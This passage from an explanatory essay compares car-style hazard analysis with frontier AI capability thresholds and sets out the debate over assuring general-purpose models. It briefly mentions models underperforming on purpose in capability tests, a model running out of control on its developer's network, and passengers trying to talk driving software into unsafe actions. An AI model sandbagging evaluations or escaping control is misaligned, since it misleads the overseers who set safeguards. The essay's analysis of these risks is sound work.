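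Frontier developers have responded with capability thresholds, which specify in advance the safeguards a company must have in place once a model can do a particular thing. The Google DeepMind framework that McDermid and colleagues reviewed has thresholds for acquiring resources autonomously, helping with biological threats, automating cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

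Car engineers would start with a hazard, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, and work backwards to its causes. McDermid and colleagues observe that the thresholds are neither hazards nor failures in this sense. They compare the thresholds to an aircraft engine bursting, which can damage so many systems at once that engineers analyse it separately.

| | Hazard analysis | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
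| Starting point | A way for someone to get hurt in a stated setting | Something the model is able to do |
| Evidence | Tests of parts, braking trials, records from the site | Sets of tasks, and experts trying to get the model to do harm |
| When safeguards apply | In operation and in trials | From the moment a model may reach the threshold, even inside the company |
| What it can give a regulator | An estimated rate of injury | A level, and a list of safeguards |
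| Commonest gap | Hazards that nobody listed | How likely harm is, and how large |

Thresholds suit a system whose uses nobody can list, because the tester doesn't have to predict who will misuse the model or where. Thresholds also depend on the tests bringing out what the model can do, a difficulty car makers don't face with braking distances. If a model underperforms on purpose, or the testers give it poor tools, they will place it below a threshold it has already crossed.

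### Should general-purpose models be assured at all?

Several system-safety specialists think the frontier approach starts in the wrong place. Khlaaf distinguishes what a system is meant to do from the harm it may cause while doing it. A self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it mustn't cross a lane boundary if that forces another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. In her view, making a model's goals match human values is a requirement of the first kind, and developers who call it safety can leave out requirements of the second kind. She also thinks it is unproductive to presume that a general model must first be evaluated for every conceivable task.

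Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He argues that safety belongs to a whole system of people, software and procedures, so no model can be safe in isolation and "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. A weather model that makes mistakes can be part of safe aviation because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to a sudden change, while a face recognition model that makes almost no mistakes can do great harm in the wrong hands. For many safety-critical uses, he would choose a simpler system that engineers can analyse. UL 4600, which Philip Koopman did most to write, similarly ties a safety case to a stated use. Khlaaf and Myers West add a political objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of replacing established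 limits on risk, which democratic institutions ought to set, with looser ones of their own.

Frontier AI researchers answer that much of the danger arises before anyone has chosen a use for a model, or outside the uses its developer chose. Buhl and colleagues are concerned with significant harm to large groups of people, and note that existing systems can already help with cyberattacks. Unlike a car locked in a garage, a model in internal use can do harm by acting on a company's network months before its release, which is why OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that stage. Theft is the clearest case, because an ODD binds only the operator who wrote it, and a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can use the model for anything. DeepMind's security measures therefore concentrate on keeping the weights from leaving the company.

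The system-safety writers have the better argument about deployed products. Testing a model against a cyber-capability threshold would not reveal that it drops allergies from discharge letters, so a hospital that relied on the developer's framework would have assessed the wrong thing. But limiting the hospital's use would not address a stolen copy of the model or an agent operating out of control on its developer's network. Using simpler systems for critical tasks would avoid many hazards, though the general models that already exist would remain.

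McDermid and colleagues would combine the two, with a safety argument for the general model feeding into separate arguments for each system that uses it. Carmakers already try something similar under ISO 26262, which allows a supplier to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three worked on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel or to the rear axle, and found that covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. The necessary institutions are also missing. A maritime agency can approve a ship that plans its voyages with a language model, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to examine the model itself.

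### Does end-to-end driving bring cars closer to the general case?

End-to-end driving software, such as Wayve's, loses part of what made cars easier to assure, because a single learned network has no obvious place for a contract between perception and planning like the one FiveAI's Whiteside described. Engineers test the network to find out what it has learned, as they do with a language model.

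Driving software built on a general-purpose model may inherit that model's types of failure. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a system that learned in France and then drives in Germany. An engineer would have to check whether the signs look the same, mean the same and are the same size, since size affects how far away a car can read them. Taking instructions in ordinary words adds another risk, because a passenger can try to persuade the software to do something it shouldn't. Wayve has experimented with driving models that take such instructions.

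The task remains narrow, though. The network can only steer, accelerate and brake, and a simple independent system can override it. Automatic emergency braking, which American rules will require on new passenger cars by September 2029, already does this, though it can't undo every bad decision. Crashes can still be counted and compared with those of human drivers, and stolen software could only be used to drive cars. End-to-end driving systems therefore resemble frontier models in how little engineers can deduce from the design, but the harm they can do is similar to that of a conventional car. Because single components provide less evidence, the safety case has to rely more on simulation and road miles.
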